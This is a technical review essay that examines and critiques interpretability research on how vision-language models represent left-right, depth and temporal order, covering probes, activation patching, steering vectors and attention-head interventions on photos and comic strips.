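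Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, mirrored the horizontal position codes inside the vision encoder without changing the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B then gave the same answer as they did for an actually flipped image on 84% to 93% of left-right questions. Some of this effect is due to disruption alone, because randomly reordering the columns of position codes also changed many answers. But random orders that reversed the left-right order of the two objects changed answers 19 to 31 percentage points more often than those that preserved it.

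Position codes in the encoder clearly influence the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the influence passes through the object words. The result fits equally well with the rival account in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) that the vision encoder supplies most of the layout information.

### Steering with spatial IDs

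If the model reads an object's location from the word that names it, changing the spatial ID on that word should change the answer. Kang and colleagues first tested this on 100 COCO photos, asking the model whether one object was to the left or right of another. Adding an ID from the right side of the grid to the first object's word made "right" more likely, and an ID from the left side made "left" more likely, whichever answer was correct. Steering had the most effect in the middle layers, as the mirror-swapping results would suggest.

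Two further tests make it less likely that the edit has a simpler explanation, which is that it just promotes the word "left" or "right" because each word's state resembles the IDs on its side. When the second object was on the left, moving the first object's ID to the right made the model more likely to call the two objects "far" apart. When the second object was on the right, the same edit made "far" less likely. Moving an object's ID to a position between those of two other objects also made the model more likely to agree that the object was between them.

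The larger test covered 11 models on COCO-Spatial. For each question, the researchers used the IDs most likely to reverse the model's belief and counted a swap when the more probable of the two answers changed. The median swap rate was about 64% with spatial IDs (they report both 64.4% and 64.6%) and 29.5% with noise vectors. They also report that spatial IDs did 43.6% better than chance, but this is an average, so it doesn't match the difference of about 35 percentage points between the medians.

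An edit that made the model choose at random between the two answers would swap about half of its beliefs, so 64% is well short of full control. The noise result shows that the size of the edit can't explain the whole effect. However, the researchers reported results from the three layers where spatial IDs worked best and used the same layers for noise, so the comparison favours the spatial IDs.

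The push was also very large. The edit to a word's state was

h ← h + Δ(c, r) − Δ(5 − c, r)

where the last term is the ID from the mirror-image column. Before adding them, the researchers scaled the IDs relative to the word's own state, with a strength of α = 5. At α = 1 an ID is as long as the word's entire hidden state, so at α = 5 it is five times as long.

Kang and colleagues write that subtracting the opposite ID brings the length back down. For IDs from the outer columns, the subtraction should make the change longer, because these IDs point in largely opposite directions. On a perfectly regular square grid, the total change would be about 7 to 9.5 times as long as the original state. Later layers rescale each state before using it, so little of the word's own content would be left. This probably explains why noise swaps so many beliefs. The noise vectors in the control matched the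 length of the IDs, so if the researchers added only one, it disturbed the state less than a pair of opposite IDs did.

They also tested whether it matters which word the ID comes from and which word receives it, using the object words and the words "left" and "right" in the question. The table gives the steering success rates.

| Model | Object-word ID on object word | Object-word ID on "left"/"right" | "Left"/"right" ID on object word | "Left"/"right" ID on "left"/"right" |
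|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 81% | 48% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen 7B | 72% | 48% | 39% | 6% |
| LLaVA 7B | 46% | 26% | 31% | 30% |
| LLaVA 13B | 48% | 15% | 19% | 8% |

In every model, IDs worked best when they were both taken from and added to object words. But neither LLaVA model reached 50%, and in the Qwen models the same IDs also had a considerable effect on the words "left" and "right". The researchers attribute this to attention spreading location information to neighbouring words. A noise result for each column would show how much of the effect is just damage caused by the intervention.

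### A follow-up with smaller pushes

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, ran a similar test on ten VLMs with better controls. They asked which quadrant of the photo an object was in. Their direction was the average state of the object's word for the target quadrant minus its average state for the correct quadrant. They computed it from images other than the test image and compared it with a random vector of the same length.

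At each model's best layer, steering along the real direction produced the target answer 8 to 33 percentage points more often than steering along the random one. Steering along the wrong axis, or on a word that didn't name the object, had an effect within about 3 points of zero. This supports the idea that both the direction and the word matter.

Wang and Xu also used α = 5, but their α multiplies the raw difference between the two averages, without scaling it to the length of the word's state. At α = 1, the edit moves the word's state by exactly the average distance between two quadrants. If the model relied mainly on the word's location at that layer, this should often change the answer. When the prompt asked for only the answer letter, the edit changed at most about 5% of answers beyond the random baseline.

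One explanation is that the edit affects a single layer, and later layers can recover the true location from the image. Another is that the word holds just one of several copies of the location. Either way, the location stored on the word has much less influence at its natural size than the 64% figure suggests.

Left and right were also easier to steer than above and below. On questions made from COCO-Spatial, the direction beat the random one by 21 points for left-right answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 17 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. For above-below answers, the differences were 6 and −1 points, respectively.

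### Confusing depth with height

Spatial IDs form a flat grid, so Kang and colleagues asked how a model handles depth. They steered LLaVA-1.5-7B with IDs from different heights in the image. The IDs that made "above" more likely also made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely. The model seems to use an object's height in the image to answer questions about its depth.

It is less clear whether "above" is confused with "front" or with "behind". The figure caption pairs "above" with "front", which matches the steering result, but the researchers write in the text that the word states of "above" and "behind" overlap. Pairing "above" with "behind" would make more sense for photographs, where things farther away on the ground appear higher up.

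Cui, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B treated the higher object as the farther one in 84.9% of the depth questions where that photographic cue applied. The higher object was actually farther in the same share of those questions. Mirroring the vertical position codes in the vision encoder changed 51% of the answers that followed the cue and 17% of those that went against it.

### Tracing wrong answers to a part of the model

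Spatial IDs might also help explain why a model gets a question wrong. The vision encoder might locate the object badly, the location might not reach the words that name the object, or the language model might misuse a correct location. Kang and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, the two models that made the most mistakes on COCO-Spatial.

The researchers projected the states of the two object words onto the horizontal and vertical axes to recover the locations the model had stored. When the model answered wrongly, these locations tended to contradict the true ones. They conclude that the language model was correctly using inaccurate locations. This is a correlation across many questions, so some mistakes may have other causes.

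Next, Kang and colleagues blurred either the object or one of four other regions of the photo. Blurring another region tended to matter more, relative to blurring the object, on questions LLaVA got wrong than on those it got right. They therefore attribute LLaVA's errors to its vision encoder failing to detect the object. Llama showed no such difference, so they attribute its errors to the step that moves information from the image to the words.

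I don't think this test can separate the two explanations. If the encoder represented the cup perfectly but an attention head copied the wrong patch's location to the word "cup", blurring the cup would also have little effect. Finding no difference in Llama is also weak evidence for any particular fault.

The researchers also added the correct spatial IDs to the object words and measured accuracy on their synthetic images. Adding them at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy by 13.4%, while Llama's rose by at most about 1%, when they were added in the middle layers. LLaVA's language model can evidently use a correct location when given one. But the edit bypasses both the encoder and the transfer to the words, so it doesn't show which of them had failed.

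In other models, many mistakes seem to depend little on where the objects are. Cui, Yang and colleagues swapped the two objects in the question, which should reverse a left-right or above-below answer. The answer stayed the same for 64% to 93% of the errors in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B. Some of these models may be biased toward one answer, or fail to connect the location to the right word.

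### Training a model to store better locations

Kang and colleagues noticed that models easier to steer with spatial IDs also tended to be more accurate on COCO-Spatial, so they tried training a small model, Qwen2-2B, to produce better spatial IDs.

Each training batch had 15 synthetic images of the same object in different places. For each image, the researchers took the state of the object's word at layer 11 and subtracted the batch average to get the model's current spatial ID. They trained the model on the ordinary language-modelling loss plus a term, based on cosine similarity, that decreased as this ID got closer to the correct one. They compared this with training on the ordinary loss alone.

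Both versions started at 77% on COCO-Spatial and reached 84% after 1,600 steps. By 3,200 steps, the version with the extra spatial loss had reached 91%, while the other had plateaued at 85%. The ordinary loss was below 0.01 by step 1,600, so it provided little further training signal, but the spatial loss was still falling.

The gain carried over from synthetic images to real photos, which is encouraging. However, the extra loss gave the model each object's exact location, which the comparison model did not receive in this form. Training a control model to predict coordinates in some other way would show whether spatial IDs are a particularly good target. The researchers updated only parts of the last six blocks of the vision encoder, so the improved location information stored on the words came from changes to the encoder's output.

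### Time in video models

The same methods gave similar results for time. Kang and colleagues reversed the frame order of videos and found that swapping the object words again had an effect in the middle layers of LLaVA-Video, though the results were noisier. They then extracted temporal IDs from synthetic eight-frame videos in which objects appeared at different times. Adding later IDs to a word made "after" more likely, and adding earlier ones made "before" more likely.

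LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 receive a video's length and frame count as text and have no dedicated position code for time. The researchers take this as a sign that such IDs can arise without the position codes described in their argument about attention. But the frames enter the language model in order, so their tokens' ordinary positions could supply the same information.

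## Left-right and up-down order in the vision encoder's output

Cui, Prakash and colleagues argue that the locations a VLM stores on words such as "cup" come from two sources. In their account, the vision encoder writes each object's position into the image tokens, and the language model infers the objects' order from the order of the tokens in its input, much as it tracks which item came second in a list. They argue that the encoder's contribution is much more important.

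Most of their images show three items in a row or column, such as a red, a green and a blue square. A typical prompt is "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". The middle item is always the reference, so the answer is one of the outer two. They also used coloured shapes, pictures of everyday objects, and composites of photos from What'sUp, a benchmark that shows the same objects in controlled arrangements. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, covers Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and a later revision adds Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Pixtral-12B.

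They first checked whether the model uses order by replacing the final token's activation with one from a run with different colours and the opposite question ("right" instead of "left"). In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching at layers up to 19 changed nothing. Patching at layers 20 to 22 made the model name the colour of the right-hand square in the original image, and patching from layer 23 onward made it name the colour of the right-hand square in the other image. So the final token first holds something like "the third one" and only later a colour.

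### Probes trained on 90 images

To see whether this order is already present when the image tokens enter the language model, the researchers trained linear probes on the projector's output. Each probe had to tell from a single token whether it belonged to the left, middle or right square, and a second set did the same for columns. They trained on tokens from 90 images and tested on 30 others, and the probes were almost always right. (Each square covers several tokens, but tokens from the same image aren't independent examples.)

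This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe could succeed by learning which part of the image a token comes from. The squares were in the same three places in every image, and only their colours varied.

The researchers then applied the probes to background tokens, which they hadn't used in training. The probes labeled tokens above and below each of the three squares with that square's position, such as "left", so the predictions formed vertical strips. When the squares were in a column, the strips were horizontal, and when they were on a diagonal, the strips were diagonal too. The researchers conclude that the encoder spreads information about the objects' order over the background.

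However, a probe that had learned only a token's row and column would produce the same strips, even on a blank image. In Gemma, this is clearly part of the explanation. Its encoder adds a position vector to each patch at the start, and a probe placed there was already 100% accurate. Background tokens can't contain anything about the squares at that stage, because no patch has received information from another. Yet the probe gave background tokens in a square's column a probability of 0.90 for that square's label, compared with 0.20 for tokens elsewhere.

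Qwen2-VL's encoder supplies position information only inside its attention heads. In this encoder, the probes started at chance, and the strips formed over the first five to ten layers. The researchers suggest that the strips may be a by-product of how the encoders represent position.

To separate order from location, they made two versions of each image, one with all three squares shifted left and one with them shifted right. One spot held the rightmost square in the first version and the leftmost in the second. A probe trained on one version mostly failed on the other. Its accuracy was at most 10% in Gemma, and between 33% and 60% in Qwen2-VL from encoder layer 5 onward. Guessing would give 33%.

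However, a probe trained on both versions could label the shared spot correctly. The tokens therefore contain more than their own location, but the extra information doesn't have to be an order code. With only two layouts, a token could instead hold its own column and whether the group of squares is on the left or the right, and a linear probe could subtract the group's position from the column.

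### Swapping squares and swapping strips

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers swapped tokens between two images. Suppose the first shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the second shows blue, green and red. They replaced the tokens in the first image's left strip with those from the second's right strip, and the tokens in its right strip with those from the second's left strip. The first image still has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, but the red square's tokens now come from the right side of an image and the blue square's from the left.

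Swapping the strips in the projector's output, or in any layer up to about 24, changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answer from "red" to "blue" when it was asked for the colour to the left of the green square. Swapping only the tokens of the two squares, without the background above and below them, did not reliably change the answer at any layer.

The likely reason is that swapping only the squares gives the model conflicting evidence. The red square's tokens now indicate "right", but the background tokens around them still indicate "left". The background tokens may also contain traces of the red square, because the encoder mixes each patch with its surroundings. Swapping the strips removes the conflict, but it also replaces many more tokens. Swapping the background of each strip without the square would show whether the background is enough by itself or only has to agree with the square.

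The strip swap also gives the language model something close to the second image with its columns in the wrong order. The model still answers as it would for the second image, so it must get left and right from the tokens' content, not their order in the input. Cui, Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by moving image tokens to mirrored places in the input without changing their content. This changed only 2% to 3% of left-right answers in Qwen2.5-VL, no more than reversing the order of the rows did, and 0.3% in Qwen3-VL-4B. Mirroring the position numbers that the language model assigns to image tokens changed at most 2.8% of answers. This second test is weak in Qwen2.5-VL because those numbers barely affect attention, but in InternVL3-2B they affect it strongly, and the answers still hardly changed.

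Three results from Cui, Prakash and colleagues limit how far the encoder account applies:

- In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping strips in the projector's output had no effect, but swapping them from layer 1 onward did. This fits its DeepStack design, which adds more encoder features inside the first few layers.
- In Pixtral-12B, swapping strips worked only in layers 8 to 17. The researchers conclude that this model's language half constructs the order itself, with little help from the encoder.
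- In Gemma, swapping strips of the shifted images did not change answers about squares in a column. The researchers take this to mean that its encoder output lacks vertical order. But their probes read vertical position about as well as horizontal position, so a better description is that the information is decodable and the model doesn't use it in that form.

### Erasing the order from the image tokens

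Next, the researchers tried to remove order from the encoder's output while keeping the colours. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square that appeared alone in the middle of an image, and replaced the background tokens with tokens from an empty image.

Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from about 100% to 60% with squares, 62% with shapes and 43% with everyday objects. In the revised paper, Gemma's fell to 57%, 64% and 54%. The researchers compare these figures with a chance level of 33% and conclude that the language model partly makes up for the missing order. But the question names the middle item, so a model that picks one of the other two at random would be right half the time. Most of the scores are not far above 50%, so they give little evidence that the language model compensates, and Qwen2-VL-7B's 43% with everyday objects gives no such evidence.

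The patching results are better evidence. After the erasure, swapping only the squares' tokens flipped the answer only in the middle layers (roughly 13 to 17 in Qwen2-VL-7B). The squares' tokens all came from the middle of an image, so the language model must have added the order to them by then. This rebuilt order is relative, because when the researchers repeated the test with shifted squares, the model followed a square's place among the other squares and not its place in the image. Intact encoder output supported both answers. The researchers could use only image pairs that the model still answered correctly after the erasure, and in some conditions very few or none were left. These results therefore describe the cases where the backup worked.

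It is also unclear what information the language model uses to rebuild the order. The researchers treat the empty background as carrying no information about order, but an empty image still has a left and a right side. In Gemma, each background token carries its column from the start, so the language model could locate a square from the background tokens next to it instead of from the input order.

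The results were more extreme when Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the horizontal position code from every patch in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-2B. Accuracy on left-right questions with two options fell to between 48% and 50%, which is chance. Their photographs were harder than three squares on a plain background, so the comparison isn't exact. They did find signs of a weak backup source of left-right information. Among the few questions that the larger Qwen model and InternVL3-2B still answered consistently, mirroring both the order and the position numbers of the image tokens flipped about 30% of the answers.

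### Steering with the probe directions

If the encoder supplies the order, strengthening its signal might correct wrong answers. Cui, Prakash and colleagues tried this on 440 examples from COCO-Spatial. They asked each question with the answer options in both orders and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would give 25%. They trained new two-class probes on objects from examples the model had answered correctly, one probe for left and right and another for above and below. They then changed the vector of every image token t before the language model's first layer:

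emb_t ← emb_t + α · probe_i

Here probe_i is the probe's weight vector for position i, and α ranges from 1 to 15. The steering used all the probe's directions on all the image tokens.

The researchers call this amplification, but they add the same amount to every token, wherever it is in the image. Suppose a single number represents horizontal position, with the cup at −1 and the plate at 1. Doubling the signal would move them to −2 and 2, widening the gap between them from 2 to 4. Adding 3 to both moves them to 2 and 4, and the gap stays at 2. Adding a constant can still affect the answer, because later layers aren't linear.

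The paper also doesn't specify whether each token receives the sum of the probe's directions. If so, the tokens would receive almost nothing the probe had learned, because training a two-class probe with the usual loss moves its two weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum stays close to its random starting value. Since the probe directions did better than random ones, the researchers may have combined them differently, or the probe and random vectors may have differed in length.

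The table shows accuracy on COCO-Spatial.

| Condition | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Probe directions, best α for each example | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Random directions, best α for each example | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Probe directions, one fixed α | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Random directions, one fixed α | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Probe directions, α = 6, all examples retested | 0.71 | 0.54 |

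The highest figures, 0.82 and 0.72, come from trying every strength on each wrong answer and counting a success if any worked. That requires knowing the right answer, so the researchers describe it as an upper bound. The fixed-α figures are more realistic, but the researchers chose α on the same failures they used to measure success.

The researchers also chose α on about 70% of the failures and tested it on the rest. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the probe directions corrected 10 of 31 held-out left-right failures and 8 of 21 above-below failures, while random directions corrected 5 and 4. For Gemma, the probe directions corrected 9 of 41 left-right failures and 6 of 21 above-below failures, while random directions corrected 7 and 0. Overall, the probe directions corrected 29% of the held-out failures and random directions corrected 14%. The difference is real but much smaller than in the headline figures.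 On left-right questions, random directions worked best in both models at a strength of 15, the highest the researchers tried, so a stronger random push might have corrected more failures.

Every row of the table except the last is also based on the assumption that steering never breaks a correct answer. When the researchers retested every example at α = 6, steering corrected 37% of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures and broke 6% of its correct answers. For Gemma, it corrected 23% of its failures and broke 19% of its correct answers, so accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. Asking Qwen2-VL-2B to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 0.75, more than steering achieved at this strength, but the same prompt lowered Gemma's to 0.46.

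Steering also lowered accuracy on questions unrelated to position, by up to 5 points across seven other benchmarks at α = 6. At α = 3, no drop exceeded 2 points, and about three quarters of the corrections remained.

The results on What'sUp were stronger. With α chosen on separate failures, the probe directions corrected 15 of 33 failures for Qwen2-VL-2B and 78 of 134 for Gemma, compared with 0 and 17 for random directions. A probe trained on What'sUp also corrected 48% of Qwen2-VL-2B's left-right failures on COCO-Spatial, about as many as the probe trained on COCO-Spatial itself, so what the directions contain isn't specific to one set of images.

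### A left-right probe that corrects above-below answers

The researchers also steered Qwen2-VL-2B with the left-right probe's directions on questions about above and below, treating "left" as "above" and "right" as "below". Surprisingly, this corrected 33% of the failures, compared with 35% for the above-below probe and 2% for random directions. Yet the left-right probe could tell upper from lower objects only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

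The researchers suggest that the model has a shared code for "first" and "second" that applies to both axes. That is plausible, since reading order runs left to right and top to bottom. But if such a code were strong enough to produce nearly all of the gain, the left-right probe should probably have classified vertical positions better than it did.

Alternatively, much of the gain may have little to do with order. Every image token receives the same addition, so if that addition includes both class directions, it makes no difference which one counts as "above". The addition might make the model rely more on the image, or it might weaken a bias toward one answer. On What'sUp questions about "on" and "under", for example, 53 of Gemma's 55 failures were on images where the right answer was "on", so a shift toward that answer would correct many of them without making the model better at judging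 position.

Comparison with random vectors doesn't show that the effect is specific to order. A probe's weights are learned from real image tokens, so they probably lie along directions in which those tokens vary and to which the language model is sensitive, while a random vector mostly points in other directions. Better controls would be a probe for an unrelated property, such as colour, and a probe trained on the same tokens with shuffled labels. If either corrected a third of the failures, the effect would not be specific to order.

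### Position indices and the remaining dispute

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) give a more local account of how a model finds an object's features. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image of several coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one, then had it describe the missing shape. They found that the final token first represents where that shape is, and then its colour and shape. They call this representation of location a position ID, an index that identifies which object to look up without describing it.

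A later version, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), extends this to seven models and identifies three groups of attention heads by patching their outputs. In Qwen2-VL-7B, heads in layers 12 to 16 find the position of each object in the caption and store it on the caption's words. Heads in layers 18 and 19 select the position of the missing object, and heads in layers 20 to 27 use that position to fetch the object's features from the image tokens. This agrees well with the final-token patching by Cui, Prakash and colleagues, in which position also came before colour at around the same layers.

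It also fits the spatial IDs that Kang and colleagues found on object words, which look like the product of the first stage. In their experiments, swapping image tokens stopped working by the middle of the model, while the strip swap worked up to about layer 24. Different questions probably explain this apparent conflict. Kang and colleagues asked whether an object was on the left or the right, which the model can answer once the words hold the locations. To answer a question about a square's colour, the model has to return to the image tokens later to get the colour.

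The accounts disagree more seriously about which image tokens hold the position. An attention head selects tokens by comparing a query vector from the token that receives information with a key vector from each token that could supply it. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers calculated the average difference D between the keys of objects at two places, A and B. They added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B. When they did this in layers 21 to 28 and asked for the colour of one object, the model gave the colour of the other 93% to 99% of the time. They edited only the objects' own tokens, and the 2026 version concludes that position IDs are local to those tokens.

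Swapping the squares' tokens alone didn't work for Cui, Prakash and colleagues, although by this reasoning it should have. One difference is that they replaced whole hidden states at one layer, so later layers could have restored the original position from the unpatched background, whereas the key edit covered all the layers in which the heads fetch features. The tasks also differ, because answering "What colour is the circle?" doesn't require comparing positions. Applying the key edit to the left-right question, first on the squares and then on the strips, would show which difference matters.

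The two teams agree more about relative position. Assouel and colleagues placed a group of four objects in different corners of a larger grid, so that the same central spot had a different place within the group each time. In the Qwen models, the final token represented an object's place within the group more than its place in the image. This pattern was weaker in the LLaVA models. It matches the relative order that the language model rebuilt after the erasure, but neither result shows where the information came from.

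The strongest evidence on that question is still the experiment in which Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the encoder's position codes. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, nearly all of the effect on left-right answers came from the four of the encoder's 32 layers in which every patch can attend to every other, and the last of these had the largest effect. An encoder can also learn left and right without a language model that generates text. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) found that models with only an image encoder and a text encoder learned the relation from simple scenes and applied it to new pairs of objects.

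The encoder supplies the order, but it doesn't necessarily cause the mistakes. Assouel and colleagues studied images in which many objects shared colours or shapes, which weakened the position IDs. In a 4 × 4 grid, Qwen2-VL-7B found the missing object 59% of the time, compared with 79% when the objects were more distinct. Replacing the final token's state at layer 18 with an average from the easier images raised the score to 70%. The researchers chose that average using the correct object's position, so the model was in effect given the location and still got 30% of the answers wrong.

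Cui, Yang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-VL-3B with SpatialLadder, a version fine-tuned on spatial tasks. Combining the original encoder with the fine-tuned language model kept all of the improvement in accuracy, but combining the fine-tuned encoder with the original language model did worse than the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B. At least in this model, the encoder's output already contained enough information for better answers, and training improved how the language model used it.

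## Comic panels: a steerable reading direction and steerable attention heads

If much of the grounding happens in the language model, it should be possible to find the layers and attention heads responsible. Gandikota and Bau looked for them in Qwen3-VL-8B using comic strips. They took six consecutive panels from a comic, scaled them to the same height and joined them side by side into one wide image. The strip has an obvious reading order and clear borders between panels, so it is fairly easy to tell which panel an answer describes.

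### A direction for "read in reverse"

For the first experiment, they printed a random letter on each panel and gave the model two prompts per strip. One asked for the letter on a given panel, such as the second. The other put "Read the comic in reverse" before the same question, which made the model count from the right. They then computed a difference-of-means direction (reverse minus normal) for each layer, using the hidden states just before the answer in 500 such pairs.

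They then used the normal prompt and added the direction at one layer at a time, with α = 1. In layers 20 to 28 of 36, this switched the model's answer from the first panel's letter to the last panel's, while adding it in other layers had no effect. At the best layer, 97% of answers flipped, and the rate stayed between 92% and 99% when they reworded the question. By comparison, steering with the spatial IDs on object words required a vector several times as long as the word's own hidden state. Steering with the reverse direction is easier because it acts on the final token, from which the model produces its answer.

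The 4B version of the model behaved the same way, with a best flip rate of 98%. The 32B version reached 85% at layer 49 of 64, but the 2B version reached only 10%.

The direction also affected longer descriptions. Gandikota and Bau asked the model to describe each panel in order and added the direction in layers 20 to 28 at every generated token. They measured the order with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model describes the panels exactly from right to left and −1 if it describes them exactly from left to right. Steering partly reversed the order, raising the average correlation from −0.78 to 0.46, and 65% of the steered descriptions began with the last panel.

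Steered descriptions often opened with a phrase like "reverse order, from right to left". The researchers conclude that the model interprets the direction as an instruction to reverse its visual attention. But the direction might represent reversal in general, not just in images. Adding the direction while the model repeats a written list of six words would help distinguish these explanations.

They also compared the hidden states before the answer across questions about the six panels. They plotted 3,000 states per layer along the two directions in which the states varied most. Before layer 15, the states for different panels overlapped. In layers 20 to 28 they formed six clusters, arranged in order from panel 1 to panel 6, and after layer 30 the clusters merged again. The separation was clearest at layer 23, in the middle of the range of layers where steering worked.

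This suggests that the panel's number is a prominent part of the state in those layers. It doesn't show that the state contains a location in the image, because the six questions also use different number words. The same plot for a blank strip would show how much of the clustering comes from the question alone.

### Why one direction can't store an arbitrary order

Six panels can be put in 6! = 720 orders. Gandikota and Bau told the model in words to describe the panels in each order, such as 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, and it followed every one perfectly. They then computed a difference-of-means direction for each order. Steering with the direction for reverse order was 91.3% accurate, while the others reached only about 40%.

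That 40% probably reflects some success, and some of the directions may have had a partial effect. If accuracy means the share of answers that match the new order, a direction with no effect would score about 17% on average, because a random order leaves an average of one panel in six where it was.

Adding a fixed vector is badly suited to this task. Suppose the state before the answer represents the panels as points 1 to 6 on a line. Reversing the order requires adding 5 to move 1 to 6 and subtracting 5 to move 6 to 1, so adding the same number to every point can't work.

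The same holds in any number of dimensions. Let p_k be the part of the state that represents panel k, and let π(k) be the panel that takes its place in the new order. A fixed direction v would have to satisfy

p_k + v = p_π(k)

for all six panels. Now add up the six equations. The same six vectors appear on both sides and cancel out, which leaves 6v = 0. The only direction that works is zero, and it changes nothing.

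So even the reverse direction can't work by shifting the panel numbers. It presumably acts more like a switch meaning "count from the other end", which the model combines with the panel number in a later step. Reversing is a common operation with its own word, so it makes sense that the model has a direction for it, while there is no reason for it to have one for an arbitrary order such as 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5.

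Gandikota and Bau suggest that when the prompt lists an arbitrary order, the model looks back at the list after each panel to find the next one. If so, the order is spread over several text tokens, and the model's state at any moment needs only the current entry. That entry changes from panel to panel, so averaging tends to remove it. The failure of a difference-of-means direction therefore doesn't mean the model lacks the information.

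The researchers also conclude that no direction in the residual stream can handle questions about arbitrary panels. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they tested one direction for each reading order, not one for each panel. The clusters suggest that adding the difference between the panel 5 and panel 2 averages might well turn an answer about panel 2 into one about panel 5.

### Finding the gaze heads

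To look for a more flexible mechanism, Gandikota and Bau scored all 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B on how well their attention follows the question. They removed the letters from the panels and asked of each strip, "What is happening in the k-th panel from the left?", with k from 1 to 6.

Let A(k, j) be the share of a head's attention that goes from the final prompt token to panel j when the question is about panel k. The gaze score is

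gaze score = (1/6) × [A(1, 1) + A(2, 2) + … + A(6, 6)]

averaged over 500 strips. A head that always puts half of its attention on the right panel scores 0.5. A head that always puts 60% on panel 1 scores only 0.1, because that is the right panel for one question in six. Spreading 60% evenly over the strip also gives 0.1.

The score uses raw attention, without rescaling each head's attention to the image so that it sums to one. With rescaling, a head could get a perfect score by putting a tiny amount of attention on the correct panel and nearly all the rest on text. The drawback of raw attention is that heads that attend heavily to the whole image also get some credit.

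Most heads scored 0.05 or less, but a few scored above 0.5. The researchers call the top 100 "gaze heads". Although the search covered every layer, most of these heads are in layers 20 to 28, the same layers where the reverse direction worked. When the model describes a strip freely, their attention moves from panel to panel along with the text. If the prompt asks for the panels in reverse, their attention moves in the opposite direction.

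### Forcing the heads to attend to a chosen panel

To test whether these heads influence the answer, Gandikota and Bau changed the heads' attention scores before the step that turns scores into weights. They added a number δ to the scores of all image tokens in the target panel and subtracted δ from the scores of those in the other panels. In most experiments δ was 10,000.

Raising one panel's scores by 10,000 leaves the scores for text unchanged but reduces the weights on text to practically zero, because the weights must sum to one. Each of the 100 heads then attends only to the target panel. The paper describes the heads' attention to text as untouched, which is true only of the scores.

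They tested this on 500 new AI-generated strips in which every panel showed a different scene. They asked "What is the main action or event happening in this comic strip?", which normally produces a summary of the whole strip. They targeted each panel in turn, for 3,000 tests in total, and used Claude Sonnet to judge which panel each answer matched best.

The answer matched the target panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a random choice. Forcing 100 other heads chosen at random from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%, and forcing every head in the model gave 0.9% because the output became gibberish. When the question asked about "this panel" without saying which, forcing the gaze heads produced a match 79.4% of the time.

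The researchers counted any answer almost identical to the unsteered one as a miss, so an intervention that did nothing would score close to zero. A control result below the 16.7% baseline therefore doesn't mean that the control heads pushed the answer away from the target.

Forcing more heads raised accuracy from 36% with 5 heads to 63% with 50 and 83% with 100. Accuracy fell to 73% with 200, probably because the larger set includes heads the model needs to write coherent text. The researchers chose 100 heads using the same strips that gave the reported 83.1%, so that figure is slightly inflated.

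They also tried smaller values of δ. Accuracy was 33% at δ = 1 and already 80% at δ = 10. Setting δ = 10 multiplies the target panel's weight relative to the other panels by e²⁰, or almost 500 million, so it redirects attention nearly as completely as δ = 10,000, although they call it a far softer intervention.

Steering the heads can also change which panel the model describes in the middle of an answer. Gandikota and Bau had the model write a 300-token description and switched the target panel every 50 tokens, in a random order. The rank correlation between the targets and the panels the model described was 0.87. Under a second judging method, which hid the targets from the judge, the correlation was 0.59, and 71% of the segments matched their target, compared with 16% for control heads. The model kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3 while their content followed the targets, so the numbering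 seems to depend on the text written so far and the content on the gaze heads.

Steering the same heads also worked on ordinary photos from COCO. The researchers forced the heads' attention onto the box around an object and asked the model to name the main object in "this part of the image". The table shows how often the model named the target object, over 23,452 objects.

| Object size | Gaze heads | Control heads |
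|---|---|---|
| Large | 80.3% | 36.6% |
| Medium | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| Small | 61.7% | 18.6% |
| All | 76.5% | 25.9% |

Large objects probably have a high control result because the model would often mention them anyway. The result for small objects covers only the biggest of them. The researchers left out boxes with an area below 750 pixels, about 80% of the small objects, because such boxes contain very few image tokens. The judge was also given the target here and only had to decide whether the answer fitted, which is a more lenient test than choosing one panel out of six.

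### How much depends on choosing these heads

The control result rose from 14.6% to 38.6% when Gandikota and Bau drew the control heads from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores. These heads hardly track the panel in question, yet forcing them onto a panel often made the model describe it. Successful redirection therefore doesn't prove that a head normally selects the region, because any head forced onto a panel will copy something from it, and later layers may use what it copies. Still, the gaze heads did better by 44.5 percentage points.

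Accuracy also ranged from about 60% to 83% depending on the wording of the question, and was highest with the default wording. The gap to the control heads was at least 50 points for every wording, so the effect doesn't depend on one prompt.

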